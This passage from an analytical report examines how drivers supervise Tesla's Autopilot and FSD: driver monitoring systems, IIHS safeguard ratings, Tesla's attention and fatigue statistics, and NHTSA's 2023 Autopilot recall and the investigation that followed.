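crashes from interventions per mile = interventions per mile × probability that an intervention causes a crash

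Suppose a driver steps in once every 50 miles, and 1 intervention in 100,000 causes a crash. That adds one crash per 5 million miles, compared with one per million miles from missed errors in the earlier example. If 1 intervention in 10,000 causes a crash, interventions add one crash per 500,000 miles, twice as many as missed errors do. These figures are invented, but they show why it isn't enough to tell drivers to step in at the slightest doubt. Drivers who did so would miss fewer errors, but they would intervene more often, and often in a hurry, when people tend to overreact.

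Drivers may also misjudge what they have switched off. Wang and Zhou note that braking commonly disengages a car's speed control, whereas pressing the accelerator may end the assistance or override it temporarily, depending on the car. In some of the Autopilot crashes that NHTSA reviewed before the 2023 recall, drivers had inadvertently overridden the system.

A crash in Katy, Texas, on 19 June 2026 involved a far more drastic override. According to NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), a preliminary account published in July, a Tesla Model 3 was driving with FSD engaged on a residential street with a 30 mph limit. The street ended at a junction where traffic had to turn right. The driver overrode FSD by pressing the accelerator to 100 percent, and the car went straight on at more than 70 mph and crashed into a house, killing a woman inside. The weather was clear and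 the road dry.

The recorded data support what Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's vice-president for AI software, said in June, as The Straits Times' *Tesla driver accelerated into house in fatal Texas crash, NTSB says* noted. The data don't show why the driver pressed the pedal. The Next Web's *The driver who crashed a Tesla into a Texas home* reported that he told police he had passed out while using Autopilot, and that his phone contained searches for "Tesla FSD not aggressive enough". The Next Web also reported that the NTSB had found that the driver caused the crash, but the NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

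Nothing published so far suggests that FSD had made an error for the driver to correct, so this crash should not be counted as a failed takeover. If the data are right, the software might well have made the turn by itself. A Level 2 system has to give way at once when the driver takes control, because its design assumes that the driver's judgement is better. In Katy, that rule let a driver who may have been impatient, confused or unconscious override a system that was probably driving safely. A manufacturer could program the car to ignore a full press of the accelerator on a residential street, but it would have to be sure that no attentive driver would ever need one there.

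## What driver monitoring systems measure and change

Because drivers' attention drifts, carmakers install driver monitoring systems, which estimate whether the driver is paying attention and react when the driver seems not to be. A supervising driver has to watch the road, notice problems and act in time, and these systems mainly affect the watching.

### From the sensor to the slowdown

A driver monitoring system measures something physical, such as the force of a hand on the steering wheel, and uses the measurement to infer a state, such as "hands on the wheel". If the inferred state stays unsatisfactory for longer than a set time, the car warns the driver more and more insistently until the driver responds. As a last resort the car slows down, and some cars then keep the automation off for the rest of the trip, which is known as a lockout.

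*Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024) documented this loop in 2020 Tesla Model 3s, using Autopilot as it worked in 2021 and 2022. The cars inferred the driver's state from steering torque, the turning force on the wheel.

| Stage | What the driver sees and hears | Longest duration |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Small grey icon of hands on a wheel, a text message, flashing blue light; no sound | About 15 s |
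| 2 | Icon turns red, light flashes faster, one short tone | About 10 s |
| 3 | Two short tones | Runs straight into stage 4 |
| 4 | Large red icon, continuous tone, slowdown and lockout | About 20 s, including stage 3 |

The timing varied with the driver's behaviour and the road, and the car sometimes skipped stages. Carmakers keep the exact rules to themselves.

At 70 mph, a car travels about 470 metres during a 15-second first stage. The critical errors in the earlier worked cases left the driver two to five seconds to respond. If a driver is looking at a phone when the software errs, a monitor this slow can't warn them in time. It can reduce crashes only by getting drivers to look away less often and for less time.

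### What each sensor can detect

| Sensor | What it measures | Inattention it can miss | Attentive driving it can flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering torque | Turning force on the wheel | One hand on the wheel, eyes on a phone | A hand resting too lightly to turn the wheel |
| Touch | Contact with the wheel | One hand on the wheel, eyes on a phone | Hands in the lap, eyes on the road |
| Cabin camera | Head position, gaze, eyelids | Eyes on the road, mind elsewhere | A useful glance that the software misreads |

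A torque sensor is a poor substitute for a camera because a driver can hold the wheel without watching the road. Some drivers also trick their sensors.

Cameras come closer to measuring what matters, but they don't always get a clear view. Mueller and colleagues filmed their drivers and had trained annotators label where each one was looking. The annotators had no usable glance data for 1,229 of 3,786 first-stage warnings, with darkness and sunglasses among the causes. A carmaker's camera may do better than these research cameras, but its software still needs a rule for what to assume when the driver's eyes aren't visible.

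Even a perfect eye tracker would not measure attention. Mueller and colleagues note that no technology on the market can determine what a driver is thinking. Some drivers on the Gothenburg test track watched the obstacle and still hit it, and their gaze in the last seconds before impact would have given a gaze monitor no basis for a warning.

### Missed inattention and false alarms

The designer has to choose how much evidence of inattention should trigger a warning. This threshold is the criterion from signal detection theory, applied here to the driver monitoring system.

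A strict monitor annoys people because inattention is fairly rare, so most of its warnings can be false alarms. In a hypothetical example, a driver is inattentive in 200 of 10,000 short stretches of driving. A strict monitor warns in 180 of those 200, but also in 490 (5 percent) of the 9,800 attentive stretches, so 73 percent of its warnings are false alarms. A lenient monitor gives only 49 false alarms, but it misses 120 of the 200 inattentive stretches.

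Autopilot's torque sensor sometimes triggered warnings when drivers already had a hand on the wheel. Among the cases where Mueller and colleagues could see the driver's hands, at least one hand was on the wheel before the warning began in 52 percent of first-stage warnings. The same was true in 8 of the 9 lockouts. So some drivers lost Autopilot for the rest of the trip while touching the wheel, although they may well have been inattentive in other ways.

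Drivers also learn from false alarms what a warning means. If it usually means they should nudge the wheel, they will learn to respond that way, and they can do so without looking at the road.

### How IIHS rated the safeguards

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by US car insurers, began rating these safeguards in March 2024. To get its top rating of "good", a system must monitor both gaze and hand position, warn by sight and sound, and stop the car if the driver doesn't respond. It must also meet requirements largely unrelated to monitoring, such as being unavailable when automatic emergency braking is switched off.

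As of January 2026, IIHS's *Partial automation safeguards* listed 14 systems. One was acceptable overall, two were marginal and eleven were poor. Some of the ratings were:

| System | Overall | Driver monitoring | Attention reminders | Emergency procedures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexus Teammate | Acceptable | Marginal | Good | Acceptable |
| GM Super Cruise | Marginal | Poor | Good | Good |
| Ford BlueCruise | Poor | Acceptable | Good | Marginal |
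| Tesla Autopilot | Poor | Poor | Poor | Acceptable |
| Tesla FSD (Beta) | Poor | Poor | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| Volvo Pilot Assist | Poor | Poor | Poor | Marginal |

The overall IIHS rating is a weak guide to how well a system monitors the driver. BlueCruise shares the best monitoring score with Ford's hands-on system but is rated poor overall, partly because it got the lowest score for the other safety features. No system was rated good for driver monitoring, and eight of the 14 were rated poor. When it announced the ratings, IIHS (2024) criticized many cars for not adequately checking whether the driver is looking at the road or ready to take control. It also said many reminders come too late or are too gentle to rouse someone whose mind is wandering.

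The Tesla ratings apply to software version 2023.7.10, which preceded the December 2023 recall that added more alerts, according to IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do*. They are therefore weak evidence about the FSD that Tesla sells now. The ratings also score a system's design, so a good rating would not prove that drivers using the system catch more errors.

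IIHS also rates "cooperative steering", which lets the driver steer a little without turning off the automation. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* found that drivers whose systems allow this are more inclined to take an active role. Unlike a warning, cooperative steering gives the driver a reason to keep steering. IIHS rated both Tesla systems and Super Cruise poor on this feature.

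### A month with Autopilot's warnings

To study how drivers adapt to warnings over time, Mueller and colleagues lent Tesla Model 3s to 14 people who had never used partial automation. Each person had a 30-minute lesson in the parked car and an hour of training on the road, then kept the car for a month. The drivers covered 12,161 miles with Autopilot on and received 3,858 warnings, about one every three miles. Ninety-eight percent of the warnings ended at the silent first stage.

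| Week | First-stage-only warnings per 1,000 miles | Escalated warnings per 1,000 miles | Lockouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 262 | 4.2 | 9 |
| 2 | 284 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 3 | 328 | 2.1 | 2 |
| 4 | 331 | 1.5 | 1 |

The drivers learned to respond before the car escalated its warnings, but they also triggered the first stage more often. Mueller and colleagues conclude that the drivers had discovered "windows of opportunity", meaning they had learned how long they could do something else before the consequences became unpleasant.

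Drivers had at least one hand on the wheel at the start of 80 percent of the warnings in the first week, but only 43 percent in the fourth. Combining these shares with the first-stage rates gives roughly 52 hands-off warnings per 1,000 miles in week 1 and 189 in week 4. Warnings to drivers already touching the wheel fell from about 210 to 142, presumably because drivers learned how firmly they had to hold it. Total warnings therefore rose only modestly, even though warnings for hands-off driving, which the system was meant to discourage, more than tripled.

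Drivers whose hands were off the wheel took about 2.6 seconds to put one back after a warning began, and this hardly changed over the month. But by week 4, they took both hands off again about a second sooner after the warning ended than they had in week 1.

Drivers' gaze is harder to interpret. Around first-stage warnings, the share of time they spent looking down or over the shoulder rose by 9 percentage points between the first and fourth weeks, while the share spent looking at the car's display fell by 8, so the share spent looking at the road can't have changed much. The share of time spent on activities such as using a phone or eating also rose by 9 points, which is a worse sign, although the annotators counted talking to a passenger in the same category.

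The warnings took drivers' eyes off the road. Before a first-stage warning, drivers looked at the road 77 percent of the time and at the display 12 percent of the time. During the warning, which appeared on the display, those figures were 56 percent and 32 percent. Since these warnings lasted three seconds on average, each one reduced the time spent watching the road by about 0.6 seconds. That reduction is small if the warning rouses a distracted driver, but it has no benefit if the driver was already paying attention.

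Lockouts seem to have had more effect than the mild warnings, but the evidence is limited. Only four of the 14 drivers had any lockouts, and one of them had 12 of the 16. That driver had fewer lockouts as the weeks went by and responded faster. But three of the four tried to switch Autopilot back on after a lockout, in one case two seconds later, so they may not have understood the message. Lockouts may not be unusual among owners. IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* describes a survey in which about 40 percent of Autopilot and Super Cruise users said their system had at some point switched off and would not reactivate, though some had confused a temporary suspension with a lockout.

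The study had only 14 drivers, 12 of them men, so the exact percentages could easily be different elsewhere. The drivers were getting used to a new car as well as to Autopilot. The study had no comparison group driving without warnings, and inattention in such a group might have grown even faster. The annotators examined only the periods around warnings, so the study doesn't show how attentive the drivers were on the rest of their trips.

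### Do warnings help drivers handle hazards?

A driver can comply with the monitor without getting any better at catching errors. In a study by Mueller and colleagues, drivers usually stopped the warnings with actions that don't require looking at traffic. They nudged the steering wheel in 66 percent of warnings, turned a scroll wheel on it in another 14 percent, and used another part of the body, such as a knee, in about 3 percent.

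There is good reason to think that even grudging compliance helps, because shorter glances away from the road leave less time for errors to go unseen. Suppose a driver must see an error within three seconds of its first sign to correct it. One driver looks away six times an hour, for 20 seconds each time. Any error that begins in the first 17 seconds of a glance is seen too late, so this driver has 102 dangerous seconds an hour. Another driver has learned to look back in time to avoid the warnings, and looks away 24 times an hour for five seconds each time. Both spend two minutes an hour not watching, but the second driver has only 48 dangerous seconds. Sixty two-second glances would also add up to two minutes, but with no dangerous seconds.

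A monitor that breaks long lapses into short ones can reduce the miss probability without making drivers more attentive overall. The calculation is optimistic because it assumes that drivers understand the scene the instant they look up. Shortening lapses also doesn't help a driver who is looking at the road but trusts the car too much.

The reminders in the Gothenburg experiment evidently did not correct drivers' belief that the car would act. They may still have prevented some collisions, but the experiment had no group without reminders for comparison.

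Real-world recordings don't yet show whether drivers whom a monitor classed as attentive handled conflicts better than the others. The takeover clips that Wang and Zhou collected can't be used to check this because they contain no video of the driver.

A carmaker could test whether stricter monitoring helps drivers correct the software's errors. It could give randomly chosen owners a stricter monitor, leave the driving software unchanged, and count how many errors each group corrected in time. Mueller and colleagues suspect that earlier warnings and faster escalation would remove some of the opportunities for inattention that drivers in their study found, but they say this needs testing.

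### Tesla's 513 million lane changes

Tesla's main statistic on attentiveness is that 2.5 percent of FSD's lane changes came within seven seconds after the monitoring system warned the driver. The data cover North America from 6 October to 5 December 2025.

The 2.5 percent includes both requests to look at the road, which preceded 0.6 percent of the lane changes, and requests to put hands on the wheel. About three-quarters of the lane changes with a warning had only the hands request, so the 0.6 percent is the better measure of whether drivers appeared to be looking at the road. The 0.6 percent amounts to about 50,000 lane changes a day, and the rate was nearly the same on highways (0.57 percent) and other roads (0.62 percent).

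The difficulty is that Tesla uses the absence of warnings to show that drivers are attentive, when the monitor's ability to detect inattention is part of what it needs to prove. If *p* is the true share of lane changes with an inattentive driver, then:

warning rate = p × P(warning, if inattentive) + (1 − p) × P(warning, if attentive)

If the monitor wrongly warns an attentive driver to look at the road before 0.1 percent of lane changes, the same 0.6 percent warning rate could come from fleets with very different levels of inattention, depending on how much of it the monitor detects.

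| Inattentive drivers who get a warning | Implied share of lane changes with an inattentive driver |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.6% |
| 20% | 2.5% |
| 5% | 10% |

A good camera might belong in the top row if "inattentive" means only looking at a phone for several seconds, but if the word also covers daydreaming or trusting the car to check its own blind spot, the bottom row is at least as plausible.

A maker could also lower the warning rate by weakening the monitor. If the monitor allowed longer glances, so that 10 percent of inattentive drivers got a warning instead of 20 percent, the rate in the example would fall from 0.6 to about 0.35 percent even though drivers behaved the same. Tesla states that its warnings adapt to the driving context and the driver's behaviour, so the threshold for a warning may already vary from one lane change to the next.

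Tesla partly avoids this problem in another part of its dossier by measuring gaze directly. It compared 16,013 lane changes on FSD with 12,294 manual ones, all in its European engineering cars, and recorded where the driver looked in the five seconds before the car crossed the lane line. It counted a relevant check if the driver looked at least once at a side mirror, a side window, the rear-view mirror or the screen.

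| Direction | On FSD | Driving by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 92.4% | 90.7% |
| Right | 91.8% | 81.4% |

Tesla considers this strong evidence against complacency. It counts against the idea that supervising drivers stop looking, and unlike the warning statistic, it includes a comparison with manual driving. But Tesla trains these engineering drivers. Tesla says demonstration drives by people not trained as safety drivers gave consistent results, but a demonstration is probably too short for anyone to become complacent.

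A glance at the screen also counts as a check, whatever the driver was looking at on it. Drivers steering by hand decide when to change lanes, so some may have checked the mirror before the five seconds began. The monitoring network whose reliability is in question also classified the glances. Independent annotators could label a random sample of video from ordinary owners, including periods without a warning, and compare their labels with the monitor's.

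### Tesla's fatigue statistic

Tesla also reports 67 percent fewer fatigue events with FSD than in manual driving on North American highways in 2025. The monitoring system detected 701 events in 1.58 million miles with FSD (0.44 per 1,000 miles) and 2,744 events in 2.05 million miles of manual driving (1.34 per 1,000 miles).

Tesla doesn't define a fatigue event in its account of the comparison. Elsewhere in the dossier, it says that its drowsiness warning uses the cabin camera and responds to "fatigued driving patterns". If those patterns include weaving within the lane, FSD would reduce fatigue events by steering, however sleepy the driver was.

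Time of day might explain part of the gap, since Tesla's fleet-wide studies don't control for it, but it probably can't explain all of it. If fatigue events were six times as common per mile at night, and a third of manual miles were at night, using FSD only in daylight would make its fatigue-event rate only about 62 percent lower than the manual rate. Tired drivers could also be more likely to switch FSD on, which would raise its rate.

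Tesla's dossier records about 1.2 billion highway miles on FSD in the 2025 data. The fatigue comparison uses roughly 0.13 percent of them and an even smaller share of the manual miles, and Tesla doesn't explain how it chose the sample.

FSD may reduce fatigue, because steering for hours is tiring. But Biondi and colleagues measured lower arousal in drivers using Autopilot, which is hard to reconcile with a threefold drop in drowsiness.

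### Monitored supervision or unmonitored driving?

A comparison with manual driving is a better argument for Tesla than the warning statistics. People who drive by hand also text and nod off, and many cars do nothing to interrupt them. A supervised car checks the driver continuously and can stop if the driver doesn't respond. Monitored drivers supervising automation might therefore have fewer long lapses than unmonitored manual drivers, even if they have more short ones.

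In a companion to the Autopilot study, IIHS and MIT followed drivers for a month as they used Volvo's Pilot Assist, a system with weak driver monitoring. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* reports that they were much more likely to check their phones, eat or do other things with their hands and eyes when using the system than when driving unassisted. Some did this more as they grew comfortable with the system, and others did it from the start.

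Pilot Assist was rated poor for both monitoring and reminders, so a strict camera-based monitor might produce a better result. The comparison also measures distracting activities rather than crashes. A glance at a phone may be less dangerous when the car is keeping itself in the lane.

A carmaker can monitor drivers without driving automation. Tesla's fatigue comparison relies on cars that detect drowsiness during manual driving. If warnings prevent crashes, Tesla should not credit that benefit to FSD, because a manually driven car could give the same warnings.

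### How Tesla's attention rules have changed

Tesla can change what it demands of drivers with a software update. The cars in the month-long Autopilot study went through 12 software versions, none of which used the cabin camera for Autopilot's driver monitoring. The December 2023 recall update brought more alerts. By late 2025, FSD in North America monitored drivers through both the camera and the steering wheel, but the lane-change data show that it still prompted them to put their hands on the wheel more often than to watch the road.

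In its application for Europe, Tesla requested an exemption from the UN regulation on such systems so that FSD would not issue hands-on requests on any road as long as the camera could monitor the driver. This would weaken supervision little if gaze monitoring works well, because drivers can satisfy the hands-on requirement with a knee. But it would remove a backup for when the software misinterprets a clear image of the driver's face, and it would leave the driver's hands further from the wheel and free to hold a phone. IIHS requires systems to monitor both hands and gaze for a good rating.

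Tesla's own numbers make it harder to justify its request that FSD be free to start manoeuvres regardless of the driver's detected state. If only 2.5 percent of lane changes follow a recent warning, holding those back until the driver responds would delay 1 in 40. An exception could cover urgent lane changes, such as when the car is about to miss an exit or its lane is closing. In the other cases, if the car didn't wait, it would start a manoeuvre that needs supervision just after its monitor had detected signs that the driver wasn't supervising.

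## The 2023 Autopilot recall and what followed

In December 2023 Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars, nearly all it had on US roads, because Autopilot's safeguards might not stop drivers from misusing it. The recall followed a two-year NHTSA investigation that drew on hundreds of crashes. The crash files record what ordinary owners did in the seconds before a real collision and whether Tesla's monitoring system had warned them. Volunteers in a simulator may behave differently because they know that nobody will get hurt.

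### Crashes at emergency scenes

NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, PE21-020, on 13 August 2021, after eleven Teslas with Autopilot or its cruise control switched on had crashed since January 2018 at scenes where first responders were dealing with an earlier incident. The crashes injured 17 people and killed one. According to NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2021), most happened after dark, at scenes with warnings such as emergency lights, flares, cones and an illuminated arrow board. The evaluation covered an estimated 765,000 cars. From the start, NHTSA planned to assess how Tesla monitors and enforces the driver's attention, as well as what the software could detect.

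On 8 June 2022 NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA22-002. It now covered 830,000 cars, almost every car Tesla had sold in the United States since the 2014 model year (Fortune, 2022). NHTSA was studying 16 crashes with emergency or road-maintenance vehicles, all on controlled-access highways, the roads Tesla designed Autopilot's steering for.

NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022) gives evidence against the idea that a hand on the wheel means a driver is supervising. In the crashes with video, the first responder scene would have been visible for an average of 8 seconds before impact, or about 250 metres at 70 mph. All eleven cars with more detailed data had registered the driver's hands on the wheel leading up to the crash, yet none of the drivers took evasive action between five and two seconds before impact. Nine of these cars gave no attention alert until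 the last minute before impact, and four of the nine gave none at all after the driver last switched Autopilot on.

On average, Autopilot disengaged less than a second before impact, when the driver could do almost nothing useful.

NHTSA also examined 191 crashes closely and excluded 85 because they had other causes or there was too little information. In about half of the remaining 106, the main factor appeared to be a driver who didn't intervene or did so ineffectively. In about a quarter, it appeared to be the use of Autopilot in conditions where the owner's manual warned of limitations, such as on ordinary roads or in rain, snow or ice.

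NHTSA said that driver misuse does not necessarily rule out a defect, particularly when the driver's behaviour is foreseeable from the system's design or operation. Because a Level 2 system depends on the driver's supervision, NHTSA believes the design should help the driver supervise effectively. ISO 21448 similarly requires engineers to plan for foreseeable distraction.

### The 956 crashes

NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) breaks down the results of the agency's review of 956 crashes in which someone had initially alleged that Autopilot was in use. The agency studied 446 of them in depth, using video, data logs and event data recorders, which store a car's speed and control inputs around the time of a crash. For the other 510, which happened from August 2022 to August 2023, it relied mainly on Tesla's written accounts and had video and logs for only some.

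| Type of crash | Studied in depth | Later crashes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front of the car hit something in its path | 143 | 68 | 211 |
| Car lost grip on a slippery road | 53 | 92 | 145 |
| Driver cancelled the steering inadvertently | 55 | 56 | 111 |
| Set aside | 195 | 294 | 489 |

NHTSA set aside crashes where another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot wasn't fully on or the evidence was inadequate. It also set aside 75 crashes involving FSD Beta, so the analysis is about Autopilot, not FSD.

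The 211 frontal crashes killed 14 people. NHTSA also reports 49 injuries, although that number appears to cover only the 143 crashes it studied in depth.

For 109 of those 143, the investigators could work out how long the hazard would have been in view of an engaged driver.

| Time the hazard was visible before impact | Crashes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 | 17% |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 | 37% |
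| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 | 39% |
| Less than 2 seconds | 8 | 7% |

In 59 of the 109 crashes, the driver had at least five seconds to react. By the earlier calculation for a stopped lorry, a driver with an average takeover time needs about five seconds to stop from 70 mph, and less to swerve into a free lane. Most of these 59 drivers could presumably have avoided the crash if they had been watching the road and reacted as soon as the hazard appeared.

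Crashes in which the hazard was visible for two to five seconds are harder to judge, because whether the driver could have avoided them depends on the speed and on how ready the driver was. NHTSA argues that even a driver who can't avoid a crash can make it less severe. For example, if a car at 70 mph is three seconds from a stationary obstacle and the driver starts braking hard after a second and a half, the car hits the obstacle at about 40 mph, with a third of the kinetic energy it had at 70 mph.

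NHTSA's closing summary, *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), says that an attentive driver would have had adequate time to avoid or mitigate the collision in all 211 frontal crashes. The timing data alone can't support that claim, since they cover only about half of the crashes, and in eight of those they cover, the driver had less than two seconds.

### Drivers who met Tesla's criteria

NHTSA could reconstruct the driver's response in 135 incidents. The driver braked less than one second before the crash or not at all in 82 percent of them, and the same was true of steering in 78 percent. At least 60 percent of the drivers therefore neither braked nor steered until the last second, if at all. One second of hard braking slows a car by only about 16 mph.

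In one of NHTSA's examples, a fatal crash near Warrenton, Virginia, in July 2023, a Model Y travelling at highway speed hit the side of a tractor-trailer that was turning across its path. In another, a Model Y in North Carolina hit and seriously injured a child who had just got off a school bus. NHTSA concluded that an attentive driver would have seen the tractor-trailer in time to avoid it, and the bus and the child in time to avoid the collision or make it less severe.

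According to NHTSA, drivers crashed "despite fulfilling Tesla's pre-recall driver engagement monitoring criteria", and reactions were late or missing across all versions of Tesla's hardware. In the 2022 review, 37 of the 43 cars with detailed logs had registered hands on the wheel in the last second before the collision. A few drivers may have grabbed the wheel only then, but in the eleven emergency-scene crashes, their hands were already there. At least in these cases, having hands on the wheel met the monitoring criteria but did not lead the driver to act.

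NHTSA took the late reactions as a sign that drivers were not sufficiently engaged. Some were probably looking at a phone, but others may have been looking at the obstacle and waiting for the car to brake, as some drivers on the Gothenburg test track apparently did.

### Slippery roads and unintended overrides

In the 145 low-traction crashes, the driver had much less chance to prevent a crash. The car lost grip, usually on a wet road, and left its lane almost immediately, often hitting a barrier. Even a fully attentive driver might still have crashed. The better time to intervene was earlier, when deciding whether to use Autopilot in those conditions. Tesla recommended against it, but the car allowed it, and the driver may have expected it to be fine after many uneventful trips on dry roads.

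Autopilot combines Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane, with Traffic-Aware Cruise Control, which controls its speed. In the 111 inadvertent overrides, the driver turned the wheel hard enough to switch off Autosteer, but the cruise control stayed on. The car continued at the same speed with nobody steering, while the driver apparently believed that Autopilot was still steering. In 43 of the 55 cases that NHTSA studied in depth, the crash came less than five seconds after the override.

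Engineers call this mode confusion, meaning that the person is wrong about what the machine is doing. Tesla's hands-on check may have made it more likely. Autopilot detected the driver's hands by the turning force on the wheel, but too much force cancelled the automatic steering. A driver nudging the wheel to silence a reminder could therefore switch off the feature keeping the car in its lane. NHTSA blamed both driver disengagement and the system's design.

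### Weak controls on a permissive system

NHTSA's central finding was that Autopilot's system for keeping drivers engaged was too weak for a feature that was easy to switch on, worked in many places and steered firmly enough to encourage drivers' confidence. NHTSA said this mismatch left a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do.

Lax driver monitoring is dangerous when combined with automation that usually works well, because drivers can stop watching the road for long stretches before anything goes wrong. The same monitoring does little harm in a car whose lane centring is so weak that the driver has to keep steering anyway. A very capable system may also be acceptable if it strictly enforces driver supervision.

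NHTSA had asked twelve other manufacturers for data and tested some of their cars. It called Tesla an "industry outlier" and described several differences:

- Autopilot resisted the driver's attempts to steer, and Autosteer switched off if the driver persisted. The other systems that NHTSA tested paused lane centring while the driver steered and then resumed by themselves. NHTSA thought Tesla's arrangement could discourage drivers from taking part.
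- The name "Autopilot" suggests that the driver is not in control. Competitors generally chose words such as "assist", "sense" or "team".
- Tesla paired its weak engagement system with more permissive operating capabilities than its competitors did.

Systems that were better than Autopilot were not necessarily good, however. When IIHS rated safeguards in 2024, it found driver monitoring poor in several other makers' systems too. NHTSA also made its comparison largely by judging designs and individual crashes rather than by comparing crash counts, partly because manufacturers learn of crashes in different ways.

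### What crash files leave out

When a driver notices the fire engine and brakes, the event is not recorded in a file like this. NHTSA therefore had a count of the errors that drivers missed but not of those they caught, and calculating the probability of a miss requires both.

The 211 frontal crashes could have occurred under very good or very bad supervision. If Autopilot had made 100,000 critical errors of this kind, drivers would have missed about 1 in 470. If it had made 1,000, they would have missed more than 1 in 5. Similarly, the 82 percent who braked late or not at all are a share only of drivers who crashed. Drivers who brake in time mostly don't crash, so a sample of collisions overrepresents late reactions.

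The files also omit any lapses that the monitoring system corrected. A monitor can prevent many crashes and still fail in every crash that remains. The files don't show how often the same people would have crashed while driving by hand.

Crashes where the driver had no time to react can be separated in the files from crashes where the driver had time and didn't use it. The second kind was common, which makes it hard to blame the crashes mainly on errors too sudden for any human to correct. NHTSA didn't need the miss probability to decide whether a defect created an unreasonable risk. It considered a pattern of avoidable crashes, together with a design that foreseeably let drivers disengage, sufficient to find such a defect.

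### Tesla's position

NHTSA presented its tentative conclusions to Tesla in meetings between October and December 2023. In its formal recall notice, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023), Tesla describes the recall as voluntary and writes that it decided to act "while not concurring with the agency's analysis" and "in the interest of resolving" the investigation.

Tesla describes the defect cautiously, stating that in certain circumstances Autosteer's controls may be too limited, or not prominent enough, to stop drivers from misusing it. In the notice, Tesla stresses that the driver is the operator of the car, must keep hands on the wheel at all times and must intervene as needed. The company had found nine warranty claims that might be related.

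NHTSA says its analysis agrees with the conclusion in Tesla's notice. Both accept that the controls may have been insufficient, but they place the fault differently. Tesla describes drivers misusing a feature and the company adding controls to discourage this, while NHTSA holds that the design itself led to the misuse.

Tesla's general position did not change afterwards. Insurance Journal (2024) reported that the company had repeatedly said that Autopilot does not make a car self-driving and is meant for a fully attentive driver with hands on the wheel. In a notice for owners, *Update Vehicle Firmware to Prevent Driver Misuse of Autosteer*, Tesla answers "Yes" when asked whether a recalled car is safe to drive, then warns that the risk of collision increases if the driver misuses the feature.

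### The remedy, item by item

Tesla delivered the remedy as a software update over the internet, starting with cars that had a cabin camera and newer computers. The update had five parts, which NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) matches to the problems they were meant to address.

| Problem | Tesla's change |
|---|---|
| Drivers cancel Autosteer without realising it | Optional activation with a single pull; an accidental steering override then cancels the cruise control too, so the car slows noticeably |
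| Drivers can use Autopilot off the highway | Stricter attention requirements as the car approaches traffic controls there |
| Drivers disengage as soon as Autopilot is on | More monitoring just after activation |
| Drivers may disengage from the task | One-week suspension after repeated forced disengagements |
| Alerts are small and badly placed | Larger text, higher on the centre screen (Model 3 and Model Y only) |

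The change to activation is the most promising for reducing mode confusion, because a driver can feel the car slowing down without reading a screen. It could prevent some overrides from ending in a crash, though five seconds or less is not long to work out what has happened.

Extra monitoring just after activation fits the MIT recordings of Tesla owners, who started looking away from the road more as soon as they switched Autopilot on. It helps less with drivers whose attention fades later.

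The suspension is a stronger version of the lockouts that Autopilot already imposed for the rest of a trip. According to NHTSA's description, a driver loses Autopilot for a week after three or five forced disengagements, depending on whether a cabin camera is available. Each forced disengagement follows three strikes, so a suspension takes nine or fifteen strikes in total. Most owners will probably not reach that number.

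The larger text should make alerts easier to notice, but it remains on the centre screen. In the month-long study of Model 3 drivers, warnings on that screen drew the drivers' eyes away from the road.

All five parts of the remedy are aimed at the driver. Tesla could also have reduced the mismatch by restricting the system, for example by preventing Autosteer from running on roads it was not designed for. It did not, and it assured owners in its notice that the remedy does not disable Autosteer. Philip Koopman, the safety researcher who co-wrote the argument about test drivers, told Transport Topics that Tesla had tried the least possible remedy to see what it could get away with (*NHTSA Seeks Information From Tesla on Autopilot Fix*).

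### Why NHTSA reopened the question

NHTSA closed the engineering analysis on 25 April 2024 and the same day opened a recall query, an investigation into whether a recall's remedy works. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) cites crashes after the update, tests of updated cars, and a part of the remedy that owners had to opt into and could easily reverse.

By then NHTSA knew of 20 crashes in cars with the remedy installed. Nine were frontal, six involved low traction and five followed an inadvertent override, so all three patterns had continued. The document that opened the investigation lists no injuries from these crashes.

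The 20 crashes in four and a half months show that the remedy did not eliminate the problem, but not whether it reduced it. The monthly count was lower than in the last year covered by the original analysis, when there were 216 crashes of these types, or about 17 a month. But NHTSA called its new count preliminary, Tesla was still rolling out the update, and nobody outside the company knew how many miles the updated cars had driven on Autopilot. NHTSA asked Tesla for that mileage week by week, with and without the remedy, and for the number of hands-on-wheel warnings the cars had given before and after.

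Single-pull activation was opt-in. In cars already on the road, the update left the double pull as the default, and owners had to find the new setting in a menu. NHTSA's testers found that a driver could change the setting back while driving. Making the change optional is an odd way to address mode confusion, because drivers who are confused about what Autopilot is doing are unlikely to look for a setting that would help.

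NHTSA's test centre also compared pre-recall and updated software with the cabin camera obscured, and could not identify any difference in when the warnings began. NHTSA also wanted to know why Tesla had since changed the sensitivity of the extra monitoring after activation.

Tesla had also released updates outside the recall to reduce hydroplaning crashes and high-speed collisions in turn lanes. Both dealt with conditions that NHTSA had raised before the recall, and none of the five recall items specifically addressed cars losing grip. NHTSA asked Tesla why these updates weren't part of the recall and how many crashes they had prevented.

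Almost every recalled car has the update. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) lists 2,007,492 cars, or 98.8 percent, as remedied by the end of 2025. But a car counts as remedied once Tesla has completed the update, whether or not its owner has ever turned on single-pull activation, so the figure does not measure whether drivers are paying attention.

The public still does not know whether the remedy works. Tesla sent its first answers on 1 July 2024 and requested confidentiality for all of them, so no public version exists, according to NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Information Request sent to Tesla* (2024). In late August, NHTSA (2024) gave the company until 4 September to finish answering the questions about the separate updates. No later step in the query appears to be public. A Digital Trends timeline published in October 2026, two and a half years after the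 query opened, lists the opening but no outcome.

### Sleeping drivers

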